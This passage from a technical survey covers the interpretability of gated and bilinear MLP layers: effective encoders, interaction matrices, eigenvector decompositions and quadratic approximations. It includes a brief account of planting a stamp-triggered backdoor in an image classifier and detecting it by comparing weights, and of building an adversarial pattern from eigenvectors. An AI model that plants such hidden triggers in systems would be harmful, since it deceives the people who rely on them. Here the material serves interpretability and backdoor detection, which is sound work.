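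Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the prediction on 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they computed the mean angle of the encoder direction over strong activations only. The means cluster around W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate, roughly as the derivation predicts. This is good evidence for the typical direction, but a mean doesn't show how much the direction varies between tokens. A neuron whose gradient is 20° from W_up on half its tokens and 70° on the other half would also average 45°.

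Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined one neuron in layer 22. Its activations have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. Most have a positive gate, and u is positive about as often as it is negative. They report that strong activations generally divide about equally between the two signs, and that a negative gate is uncommon in most neurons. They suggest that the network uses the heavy tails to represent important features, since the strongest activations account for much of the model's behavior. The shape of the distribution alone is weak evidence for this, because the product of two independent normal variables also has a sharp peak at zero, heavy tails and an even split between positive and negative values.

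Some neurons are much less balanced. Gerstner and Schütze studied six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen because they seemed easy to interpret. In many of them, the largest activation of one sign was far larger than the largest of the other. A transcoder would lose little accuracy if it had latents for only one sign of such a neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between the two rows in 12 models, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Its absolute value was mostly close to zero, meaning the rows were nearly orthogonal, but almost every layer had outliers. In some neurons, both rows seem to detect the same concept, which they explain as double checking. The direction halfway between two orthogonal rows has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so both rows detect a concept that lies along it. The neuron is strongly positive only when both do.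 This restricts it to a quarter of the plane spanned by the rows, whereas a single row would restrict it to half. One OLMo neuron uses both rows to detect that "well" is a likely next word, for example after "Oh", and then makes it more likely. For a neuron like this, W_up + W_gate is the direction of the concept.

Long training can make the rows align. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (*Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, 2024) trained a Llama 2 7B model and tracked a neuron that produced extreme activations. The correlation between its two rows was low at first and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion training tokens. They prove that if training with a penalty on squared weights converges, and g is far from zero on every example, the two rows must be equal or opposite. If they are equal, g = u and the activation is g·SiLU(g), which is never negative and is close to g² when g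 is large and positive. W_up − W_gate is also zero, so only one effective encoder remains.

### Where the approximation is weakest

The table compares the exact gradient of a SwiGLU neuron with W_up + W_gate, assuming the two rows are orthogonal and have equal length. The activation is positive in every case.

| Case | g | u | Activation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and balanced | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 0.99 |
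| Gate much larger than u | 5 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| Weak but balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Gate barely open | 0.2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Both negative | −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −0.96 |

When g is much larger than |u|, the neuron is nearly linear in u, and its gradient points mostly along W_up. If u moves from 0.5 to −0.5 while g stays at 5, the gradient turns by only about 12°, but the effective encoder turns by 90° because the activation changes sign.

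Under these assumptions, the cosine similarity is at least 0.71 whenever g and u are both positive, so agreement is easier to reach than it may seem. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both exceed a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. A latent that read only W_up, without the gate, would pass the encoder half of this test.

Even a latent with exactly the right direction can respond to the wrong inputs. Its activation depends on the sum g + u, which is 5 both when g = u = 2.5 and when g = 5 and u = 0, but the SwiGLU activation is 5.78 in the first case and 0 in the second. The error is most serious for neurons whose rows detect different things, like the one that combines the absence of "when" with words about time, because one very strong condition can then activate the latent without the other.

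Weak activations are a problem mainly because they are so often unbalanced. In the balanced example, the gradient still has almost exactly the predicted direction, even though SiLU is far from linear at 0.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski limit their claims to strong activations, and one of their experiments suggests that weaker ones are harder to describe. They gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. With each unit's strongest examples, sign-split neurons from Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder latents. With examples from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents'.

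The effective encoders fail completely when the gate is negative. In the last row of the table, the activation is positive but g + u is −3, so a latent reading W_up + W_gate would normally be off. How much this matters depends on how often negative gates occur and what the model uses them for. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) likewise describes the gating activation as mostly positive in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The output for a negative gate is also small, since SiLU limits its magnitude to 0.28 times |u|.

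Small outputs can still have a clear function. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects a neuron's activations separately for each of the four sign combinations of g and u, and applies it to a last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B whose output direction corresponds to "again". Both g and u are negative in 17.34% of cases, and the strongest of these activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The paper reports no obvious pattern in the activations where both are positive. Splitting the neuron by the sign of its activation puts both groups in the same unit, and the effective encoder describes only the group where g and u are positive.

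That example is one hand-picked neuron, but Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, found large effects across whole models. They selected the neurons whose values of g depart most from a normal distribution, then set the negative values of g to zero and left the positive values alone. Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, meaning that the models became much worse at predicting text. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

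When Kong and colleagues changed only 1% of neurons, perplexity rose and the models lost much of their ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had to change about 35% of the neurons closest to a normal distribution to raise perplexity as much, and this ability then declined far less. Negative gates therefore seem negligible in most neurons but important in a small minority. Two latents with the effective encoders would miss what negative gates contribute in that minority, and because each of these outputs is small, this might barely affect FVU.

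## Reading products from the weights of bilinear layers

Without σ, a gated MLP is a bilinear layer. Its outputs are quadratic polynomials whose coefficients an analyst can compute from the weights, so it needs no approximation. The same polynomial covers all four sign combinations of g and u, so negative gates need no separate treatment. Sharkey (2023) proposed studying bilinear layers for this reason in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Pearce and colleagues developed the idea into a method and tried it on image classifiers and small language models.

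### The interaction matrix

Choose a direction c in the layer's output space, such as the direction that raises the model's score for one token. Neuron k has a gate row w_k, an up row v_k and an output column p_k in W_down. It adds c·p_k times its activation to the output along c, so the whole layer's output along c is

Σ_k (c·p_k)(w_k·x)(v_k·x) = xᵀMx, where M = Σ_k (c·p_k) w_k v_kᵀ.

The entry of M in row i and column j is the coefficient of x_i·x_j. Since x_i·x_j and x_j·x_i are the same number, the output depends only on the sum of the two matching entries. The interaction matrix divides this sum equally between them:

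Q = ½(M + Mᵀ).

The remaining part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ), changes sign when transposed. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it is 0 for every x.

Q depends only on the function the layer computes, so swapping a neuron's gate and up rows changes M but not Q. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts agree for every output direction. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a measure of similarity between networks.

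A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors. With unit eigenvectors q_i and eigenvalues λ_i, the output becomes

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (q_i·x)².

Each term is the squared dot product of the input with one direction, multiplied by a fixed number. No term depends on any other. The smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied has 2,048 neurons per layer and inputs with 512 entries, so for any one output direction, the 2,048 products reduce to at most 512 squares. The sum of these squares is exact, but it isn't sparse, because nearly all of them are nonzero on any given token.

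Keeping the k terms with the largest |λ| gives the rank-k matrix closest to Q. This matrix is not always the best approximation on real text, because a term with a small eigenvalue still matters if inputs tend to be large along its eigenvector.

### One neuron as two squares

For a single neuron with rows w and v, and c·p = 1, the interaction matrix is ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). It has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

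λ = ½(w·v ± ‖w‖‖v‖),

and their eigenvectors point along ŵ + v̂ and ŵ − v̂, where the hats mark rows scaled to unit length.

Take w = (2, 0) and v = (3, 4). Then wvᵀ has rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and Q has rows (6, 4) and (4, 0). The dot product of w and v is 6 and their lengths are 2 and 5, so the eigenvalues are ½(6 + 10) = 8 and ½(6 − 10) = −2. The unit rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum points along (2, 1) and their difference along (1, −2), each of which has length √5. The neuron's activation is therefore

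(2x₁)(3x₁ + 4x₂) = (8/5)(2x₁ + x₂)² − (2/5)(x₁ − 2x₂)².

At x = (1, 1), the left side is 2 × 7 = 14 and the right side is 14.4 − 0.4 = 14.

If the two rows are orthogonal and equally long, the eigenvalues are ½‖w‖² and −½‖w‖², and the eigenvectors are the sum and difference directions that sign-split neurons respond to when strongly active. If the lengths differ, the eigenvectors no longer match those directions exactly. In the example, w + v = (5, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first eigenvector, but v − w = (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.76 with the second, ignoring sign. The angle between the rows affects the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Here the rows have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which makes the positive eigenvalue four times the size of the negative one. If the rows were parallel, both factors would measure the same direction and the negative square would vanish.

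With many neurons, the eigenvectors of Q need not match any neuron's direction or any feature the model uses. Suppose a layer computes (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)² for two features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors of this sum again point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first is a blend of the two features, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each, and the second is a contrast between them. Features in a language model are often not orthogonal, whereas the eigenvectors of Q always are. Writing the sum in terms of the features or the eigenvectors gives the same output on every input, so Q alone provides no basis for choosing f₁ and f₂ over the eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem mainly when many eigenvalues are large, and they suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the weights to get around it.

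### Interactions between given features

An analyst who already has a set of features can skip the eigenvectors. If the input is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, then

xᵀQx = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (f_iᵀQf_j).

The number in brackets is the interaction between features i and j, and it depends only on the weights. In the numerical example, suppose the features are the two coordinate directions. The first feature's interaction with itself is 6, the second's is 0, and their interaction with each other is 4, which counts twice. With strengths of 0.5 and 1, the output is 6 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 5.5. Computing the neuron's output directly gives the same result, since (w·x)(v·x) = 1 × 5.5 = 5.5.

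Sharkey derived this formula and contrasted it with an ordinary MLP, where one feature's effect can depend on all the others at once and does not break down into pairs. The same algebra extends to a transformer with one attention sublayer and one bilinear MLP. Without normalisation, the MLP's input is the current token's embedding plus what each attention head brings in from earlier tokens. Each product then comes from a specific pair of sources: the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, or two heads' outputs.

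Sharkey's note has no experiments, but Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used such pairs to analyse a one-layer model without normalisation that they had trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. To find out when the model predicts a quotation mark, they ranked combinations of the current token and an earlier token passed on by a particular attention head. For one head, 99 of the top 100 combined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. The features were token embeddings, so the analysis needed no learned dictionary and no text.

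Deeper layers have no ready-made set of features, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP's inputs and outputs, and used the encoder direction of each output latent as c. In their six-layer TinyStories model, the autoencoders have 2,048 latents and keep 30 active on each token. Each output latent has about 2.1 million interactions between input latents, but only 465 can contribute on a single token. Of these, 435 are between two different latents and 30 are between a latent and itself.

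The autoencoders bring back some dependence on data, because their latents depend on their training text. The interactions are exact for the dictionary's directions, but the dictionary only approximates the input, and the part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct also enters the products.

### Tests on image classifiers

A shallow classifier avoids that difficulty, because its final weights give one output direction per class. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They viewed each digit's eigenvectors as images by mapping them back to pixels. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two match the lower part. Negative eigenvectors tend to match shapes that rule the digit out, such as an upward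 curve where the top stroke should be. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero.

The eigenvectors are also fairly stable. Across five training runs with different random starting weights, the top ones had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that a model with 300 eigenvectors per digit lost less than 1% of its accuracy when they kept only the top ten.

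Training without added noise makes the eigenvectors harder to read, because they put a lot of weight on a few pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits and, in moderate amounts, raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%. Pearce and colleagues exploited this overfitting to build a faint pattern from the eigenvectors alone, confined to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. Adding the pattern to test images made the network misread them as a chosen digit far more often than adding a scrambled version did. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network computes, including on inputs unlike its training data.

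Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give a second example of a mechanism that ordinary data does not reveal. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers, then continued training on data in which every image stamped with a small black diamond had the label 9. Afterward, the network labeled 96% of stamped images as 9, but its accuracy on unstamped images did not reveal the change. They scored several similarity measures on how sharply each separated the versions of the network before and after this change. Comparing outputs on unstamped images scored 0.09, while comparing interaction matrices scored 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the output for the digit 9. The method needs a clean version of the network because it detects changes by comparing two versions.

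The clearest test against a known answer is a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. Solvers had to work out the rule used by a network that labels an MNIST image "true" if it resembles one particular image of a 1 or that image's photographic negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. The original network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. The top eigenvalue was 0.19, the next positive one was 0.02, and the most negative was −0.04. The top eigenvector is enough to do the task. Its dot product with an image is large and positive if the image resembles the target, and large and negative if the image resembles the target's photographic negative. The layer squares this dot product, so both cases count as evidence for "true".

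This rule suits a square unusually well. In general, a squared term has the same value for q and −q, and a layer without biases has the same output for x and −x. Adding biases to both projections adds linear and constant terms to the polynomial. Most of the models in the paper had no biases, but this task needed a threshold, and the model performed much better with them.

Squaring can also merge two patterns in one eigenvector. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts match strokes with different slants. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) treat this property as an advantage for concepts stored as opposites. One squared latent covers a direction and its reverse, while a standard sparse autoencoder needs two latents. But the squared latent's activation does not show which of the two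 was present.

### Choosing an output direction in a language model

In a language model, the results depend heavily on the choice of output direction c. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg first decomposed the direction for "swim" in their one-layer model and mostly found grammatical patterns that would fit any verb. They then subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "sleep", and got more specific eigenvectors. One positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence, and one negative eigenvector responds to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

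Even so, the strongest positive eigenvector combines phrases like "love to", which can precede any verb, with contexts about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". The strongest negative eigenvector lowers the score of "swim" when words related to swimming are already present. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that this eigenvector cancels a cruder prediction that the attention sublayer has already made.

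We can avoid choosing the output direction c by stacking the interaction matrices for all output directions into a three-dimensional array. A singular value decomposition of this array then finds the output directions with the largest interactions. When Pearce and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from 5, which has a horizontal one. They judged the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits. They expect the approach to be more useful when there are many output classes, though it would also take more computation.

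### A circuit for negation

The most detailed language result comes from the fourth layer of the six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues found two output latents that are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The one they call "not good" makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, while the one they call "not bad" does the same for words like "bad" and "hurt". The two latents' decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

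In a typical case for the first latent, a mother in a story tells her daughter to stay away from a ladder because it was "not safe". The dangerous context favours a negative word, but after "not" the model has to favour a positive one.

The interactions resemble a logical AND. Input latents for negative sentiment have large positive interactions with input latents for negation, but each latent's interaction with itself is negligible, so neither kind can activate the "not good" latent on its own. Among the strongest interactions, the only one involving a positive-sentiment latent has the opposite sign.

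The spectrum has the same form as that of a single neuron with orthogonal rows, with two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, that stand out from the rest. To idealise, let s and n be orthogonal unit directions for negative sentiment and negation, and suppose that the two eigenvectors point exactly along s + n and s − n. Ignoring the other eigenvalues, s and n each interact with themselves with strength ½(0.62 − 0.66) = −0.02, and with each other with strength ½(0.62 + 0.66) = 0.64. Reversing the sentiment, from s to −s, changes the interaction with n to −0.64. The difference between the squared projections onto the two eigenvectors therefore gives the sign of the sentiment, provided that negation always points the same way, even though each square alone is the same for a direction and its reverse.

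This computation multiplies a signed value (sentiment) by a gate (negation). A transcoder could reproduce it with two ReLU latents if the gate were close to binary. The interaction matrix lets an analyst read the multiplication directly from the weights and see that both latents come from the same pair of directions, which the analyst would otherwise have to infer from the two latents and the text that activates them.

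Across all tokens, the two-eigenvector approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the "not good" latent. On tokens where the latent is active, the correlation is 0.76, so the best linear fit explains 58% of the variance there. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

### How many terms an output latent needs

They then measured how common this low-rank structure is. Besides the TinyStories model, they trained two models on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For output latents about two-thirds of the way through each model, they compared each latent's true activation with an approximation from the top eigenvectors. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and the average rose steadily as they added more. With two eigenvectors, most latents had a correlation above 0.75.

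These correlations cover only tokens where the latent is active, so they leave out cases where the approximation is large but the latent is off. These false positives would matter to anyone using two eigenvectors to explain the latent. Correlations on inactive tokens were generally lower, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise.

The results also depend on how long the autoencoder was trained. The table shows five autoencoders for the same layer of the largest model, each trained for twice as long as the one before. The correlations are for approximations with two eigenvectors.

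| Relative training time | Normalised squared error | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Every row uses the same bilinear layer, so the low rank is partly a property of the dictionary. Reconstruction error barely changes between rows. The mean correlation was still rising when the experiment ended, so longer training might have made the interactions even simpler.

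### More than one layer

All the language results above describe one MLP at a time. Feeding one quadratic layer into another gives a polynomial of degree 4, and a stack of L layers has degree 2^L. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a two-layer MNIST model by treating each second-layer eigenvector as an output direction for the first layer. The number of first-layer eigenvectors per digit grows as d^L, where d is the model's dimension, so two layers with d = 300 give 90,000. They do not expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

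Analysing the layers separately takes less computation but can be misleading. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a stack of three bilinear layers on photographs of house numbers and developed a decomposition that accounts for the whole stack. At the first connection between layers, decomposing each layer separately gave an effective dimension of 83, while their method gave 2. Most of the directions that looked important within one layer made little difference to the final output. They could remove about 70% of the model's internal dimensions without losing accuracy.

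Standard transformer attention uses a softmax, which is not a polynomial. To apply their similarity measure to a language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer that replaces the softmax with products of linear functions.

### The cost in performance

Pearce and colleagues compared losses on TinyStories using six-layer models with about 30 million parameters.

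| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes over the data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each pass took longer. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the bilinear model's speed advantage might disappear with faster implementations of SwiGLU. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, reports a larger test, with models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text until they reached a fixed loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers were "basically the same". In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse, possibly because the training settings were tuned for a standard model of that size.

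The image results are slightly less favourable to bilinear layers. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues compared stacks of one to four bilinear layers with ReLU networks of the same depth, and the bilinear stacks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower at every depth. They also found that ReLU networks keep improving with repeated passes over the same data, while bilinear networks sometimes do not.

These tests were all run at a far smaller scale than current language models, where a small loss in data efficiency could be expensive. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies a more immediate obstacle, which is that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear σ. Such a layer is not a quadratic polynomial, so no interaction matrix reproduces it exactly. Pearce and colleagues converted a pretrained SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to bilinear layers by gradually making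 σ linear during fine-tuning, although the survey concludes that bilinear layers require training from scratch. After 400 million tokens, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned with σ unchanged. An analyst can read the products from the converted model's weights, but those weights differ from the original model's.

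## How far weight analysis carries over to SwiGLU and GeGLU

Deployed models keep the σ that bilinear layers leave out. Since SiLU(g) is g·sigmoid(g), the activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

SiLU(g)·u = sigmoid(g)·(g·u).

The product in the last brackets is the activation of a bilinear neuron with the same weights. The SwiGLU neuron multiplies this product by a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a soft switch. GELU(g) is g·Φ(g), so a GeGLU neuron has the same form with Φ(g) as its switch. The table gives both switches and the resulting activations for u = 2.

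| g | SwiGLU switch | GeGLU switch | Bilinear activation | SwiGLU activation | GeGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 10 | 9.93 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 6 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | −2 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −6 | −0.28 | −0.01 |

If every switch were fully open or fully closed, the layer would act on each input as a bilinear layer containing only the open neurons. An analyst could compute that bilinear layer's interaction matrix from the weights, but only after running the model to find out which neurons were open for that input.

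Partly open gates cause a deeper problem, because the interaction between two features then depends on other features. Suppose a neuron's gate input g is the sum of two features A and B, and its up projection u is a third feature C, which has strength 1. In a bilinear layer, raising A from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the activation whatever B is. In a SwiGLU layer it adds 0.73 if B is 0, 1.10 if B is 2, and −0.03 if B is −2. An interaction matrix has one fixed number for each pair of features, so it cannot represent all three cases. Near g = 0 the activation is ½gu + ¼g²u plus smaller terms, and g²u is a product of three linear functions of the input.

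The SwiGLU switch is between 0.05 and 0.95 when g is between −2.9 and 2.9. For GeGLU, g has to be between −1.6 and 1.6. If the gates had the same spread in both models, Gemma's switches would therefore be closer to on-off than Llama's, but the spreads may differ.

### The part that stays exactly quadratic

In the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, guydar writes SwiGLU layers in this switched form and suggests applying the eigenvector methods for bilinear layers to them unchanged. guydar describes the post's proposals as untested, but offers a partial justification in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* As an input x grows without limit, every SwiGLU switch goes to 0 or 1, and each switch that is open for x is closed for −x. The SwiGLU outputs at x and −x therefore add up to the bilinear output at x, so if x produces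 a strong output in the bilinear layer, at least one of the two SwiGLU outputs is at least half as strong. guydar notes that inputs in real models do not grow without limit, and that some other direction might produce an even stronger output in the SwiGLU layer.

The first caveat turns out to be unnecessary, because a gated neuron's activations at x and −x add up to gu at any input size. This also gives an exact way to split the neuron:

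SiLU(g)·u = ½gu + ½gu·tanh(g/2).

The left-hand term is half a bilinear neuron. Summed over the layer, these terms have exactly half the bilinear layer's interaction matrix, so an analyst can read them from the weights. The right-hand term changes sign when x does, so no quadratic form can reproduce it. At g = 3 and u = 2 the two terms are 3 and 2.72, and at g = −3 they are −3 and 2.72. The right-hand term is nearly as large as the left-hand one whenever the switch is close to open or closed. guydar's guarantee also covers only an input that points exactly along one eigenvector, and a real input has other components that affect the switches too.

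An analyst can describe the layer exactly at a single input by using that input's activations as well as the weights. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds SiLU(g) fixed at its value for one input, which makes the layer linear in x. It applies this to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models, and takes a similar step for the GELU in Gemma 3. The resulting linear map can be wrong at nearby inputs. For a neuron with g = 3 and u = 2, it still gives 5.72 if g falls to 2 and u stays the same, while the true activation is 3.52.

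### The best quadratic approximation

A single quadratic for all inputs has to be an approximation. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the linear or quadratic function with the smallest mean squared error, for both plain and gated layers. The linear case is ordinary least squares, with coefficients

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)],

where f is the layer. Researchers would normally estimate these covariances from a sample of inputs. Belrose and Rigg instead assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so they can compute the covariances from the weights and from the mean and covariance of the inputs.

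For a plain hidden unit with input y and activation φ(y), they use Stein's lemma, which applies when y and x_j are jointly Gaussian:

Cov(φ(y), x_j) = Cov(y, x_j) · E[φ′(y)].

The only new quantity is the average slope of φ. A ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 is active half the time, so its average slope is ½ and its best linear approximation is ½y plus a constant.

A gated neuron requires the average of σ(g)·u·x_j, which has three factors. Belrose and Rigg split u and x_j into a part that g predicts and a remainder: u = α₁ + β₁g + ε₁ and x_j = α₂ + β₂g + ε₂. For Gaussian variables the remainders are independent of g, so multiplying out gives

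E[σ(g)·u·x_j] = β₁β₂E[σ(g)g²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[σ(g)g] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[σ(g)].

(The paper's printed formula multiplies α₁α₂ by the covariance instead of adding the two.) Every average on the right involves only g, so each is a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate. The same method works for a quadratic approximation, which has one more input factor.

The quadratic case requires a lot of computation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of pixel pairs, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg could not solve the linear system for this matrix directly, so they computed a solution for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and then fine-tuned it on samples. Gemma 3 4B would have about 3.3 million such products per layer.

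If a gated layer has no biases and its inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, x and −x are equally likely, so least squares fits the two terms of the exact split separately. The quadratic coefficients are then exactly half the bilinear interaction matrix, and σ affects only the linear coefficients. This is the best argument for using bilinear eigenvectors on a SwiGLU layer. The argument weakens if the inputs have a nonzero mean, which RMSNorm does not remove. The quadratic fit then gives more weight to neurons whose gates are usually open and less to those whose gates are usually closed, and each neuron also contributes a term in g².

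Belrose and Rigg did not test any of this on a gated layer. Their experiments use a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The quadratic approximation explains over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the dataset. Removing the linear approximation's four most important directions from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. The approximations therefore capture features that this network relies on.

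MNIST is a favourable case, because people have trouble distinguishing real digits from samples of such a Gaussian mixture. The Gaussian assumption may suit language models less well, because Kong and colleagues found that the gated neurons most important for perplexity and grammar were those whose gate values depart furthest from a normal distribution.

### How much a quadratic captures

Under the idealised assumption that g and u are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation of a single SwiGLU neuron is ½gu + 0.21u. It explains about 82% of the variance, 70% from the product and 12% from the linear term. The total falls to 78% if the gate's standard deviation is 2, and is also 78% for a GeGLU neuron with a standard deviation of 1. The approximation could be better or worse for a whole layer, since the errors of different neurons may cancel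 or add up.

Nobody appears to have published this number for a layer of Gemma or of one of Meta's Llama models. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) has the closest measurement, from fitting simple replacements to the layers of llama-160m, a small SwiGLU model with Llama's architecture. In an early layer, a linear map explained about 40% of the variance. Adding a bilinear term raised this by 7 percentage points, while a plain two-layer network raised it by 8, to 48.2%. Making the two-layer network bilinear as well gave 48.3%. A shorter test on TinyLlama-1.1B found a layer that was even harder to approximate, though the paper does not present this as a clean measurement.

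These results are much worse than the single-neuron estimate, but they are a lower bound because the replacements were limited in size. The original layer has 7.1 million parameters, while a full quadratic with 768 inputs and outputs has about 227 million coefficients, so a small bilinear term could miss much of what the full quadratic would capture.

There is more evidence on linear approximations of ungated layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with a linear map fitted to 10,000 tokens. Depending on the layer, this raised perplexity by 0.4% to 3.7% in GPT-2 Large and by 1.9% to 513% in Pythia-2.8B. Because the effect varies so much between layers and models, it is risky to generalise from llama-160m to Gemma.

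### Gated networks on multiplicative tasks

A gated network may still learn the same products as a bilinear one, even if an analyst can't read them from its weights. Nema and colleagues compared bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks with plain ones on tasks designed to be multiplicative or compositional. In one task, the networks learned to step from each of 400 positions on a circle to the next. The researchers turned each network's predictions into a table of transition probabilities and applied it repeatedly. The bilinear network's table stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and those of the two gated networks lasted almost as long. The tables from ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed within 10 steps.

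Nema and colleagues also trained networks to multiply two numbers modulo 97. About 25 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the multiplication tables learned by the bilinear and gated networks, while the plain networks needed more. They computed the bilinear network's tables from its weights. For the other networks, they had to run all 9,409 pairs of numbers through the network, which is possible only because the task is so small.

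The comparison between gated and plain networks is fair because both received the two inputs concatenated. The bilinear networks had an advantage because each of their projections received only one of the inputs, so they did not have to learn which quantities to multiply.

### An activation function that keeps the spectrum

Another approach is to change σ so that eigenvectors remain useful. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS):

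σ(g) = (g − c·sign(g)) / (1 + λ|g|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

Unlike SiLU, this function is as large in magnitude for negative g as for positive g. It returns 1.20 at g = 3 and −1.20 at g = −3, so all four sign combinations of g and u behave as they do in a bilinear layer. It also flattens out and never exceeds 2.

Abohwo and Mosen trained networks with one SQS layer on MNIST and decomposed the weights as if σ were absent. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, and the similarity never fell below 0.5. But they did not measure how well the resulting quadratic predicts the SQS layer's output, which an analyst would rely on. They also did not report the same similarity for SwiGLU, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance is due to SQS.

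They compared final losses using two-layer networks on images, averaged over five runs, and a four-layer transformer on TinyStories. All the layers are gated.

| σ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.143 | 0.567 | 1.907 |
| ReLU | 0.131 | 0.532 | 1.902 |
| SiLU | 0.073 | 0.361 | 1.904 |
| GELU | 0.068 | 0.360 | 1.906 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 0.389 | 1.902 |

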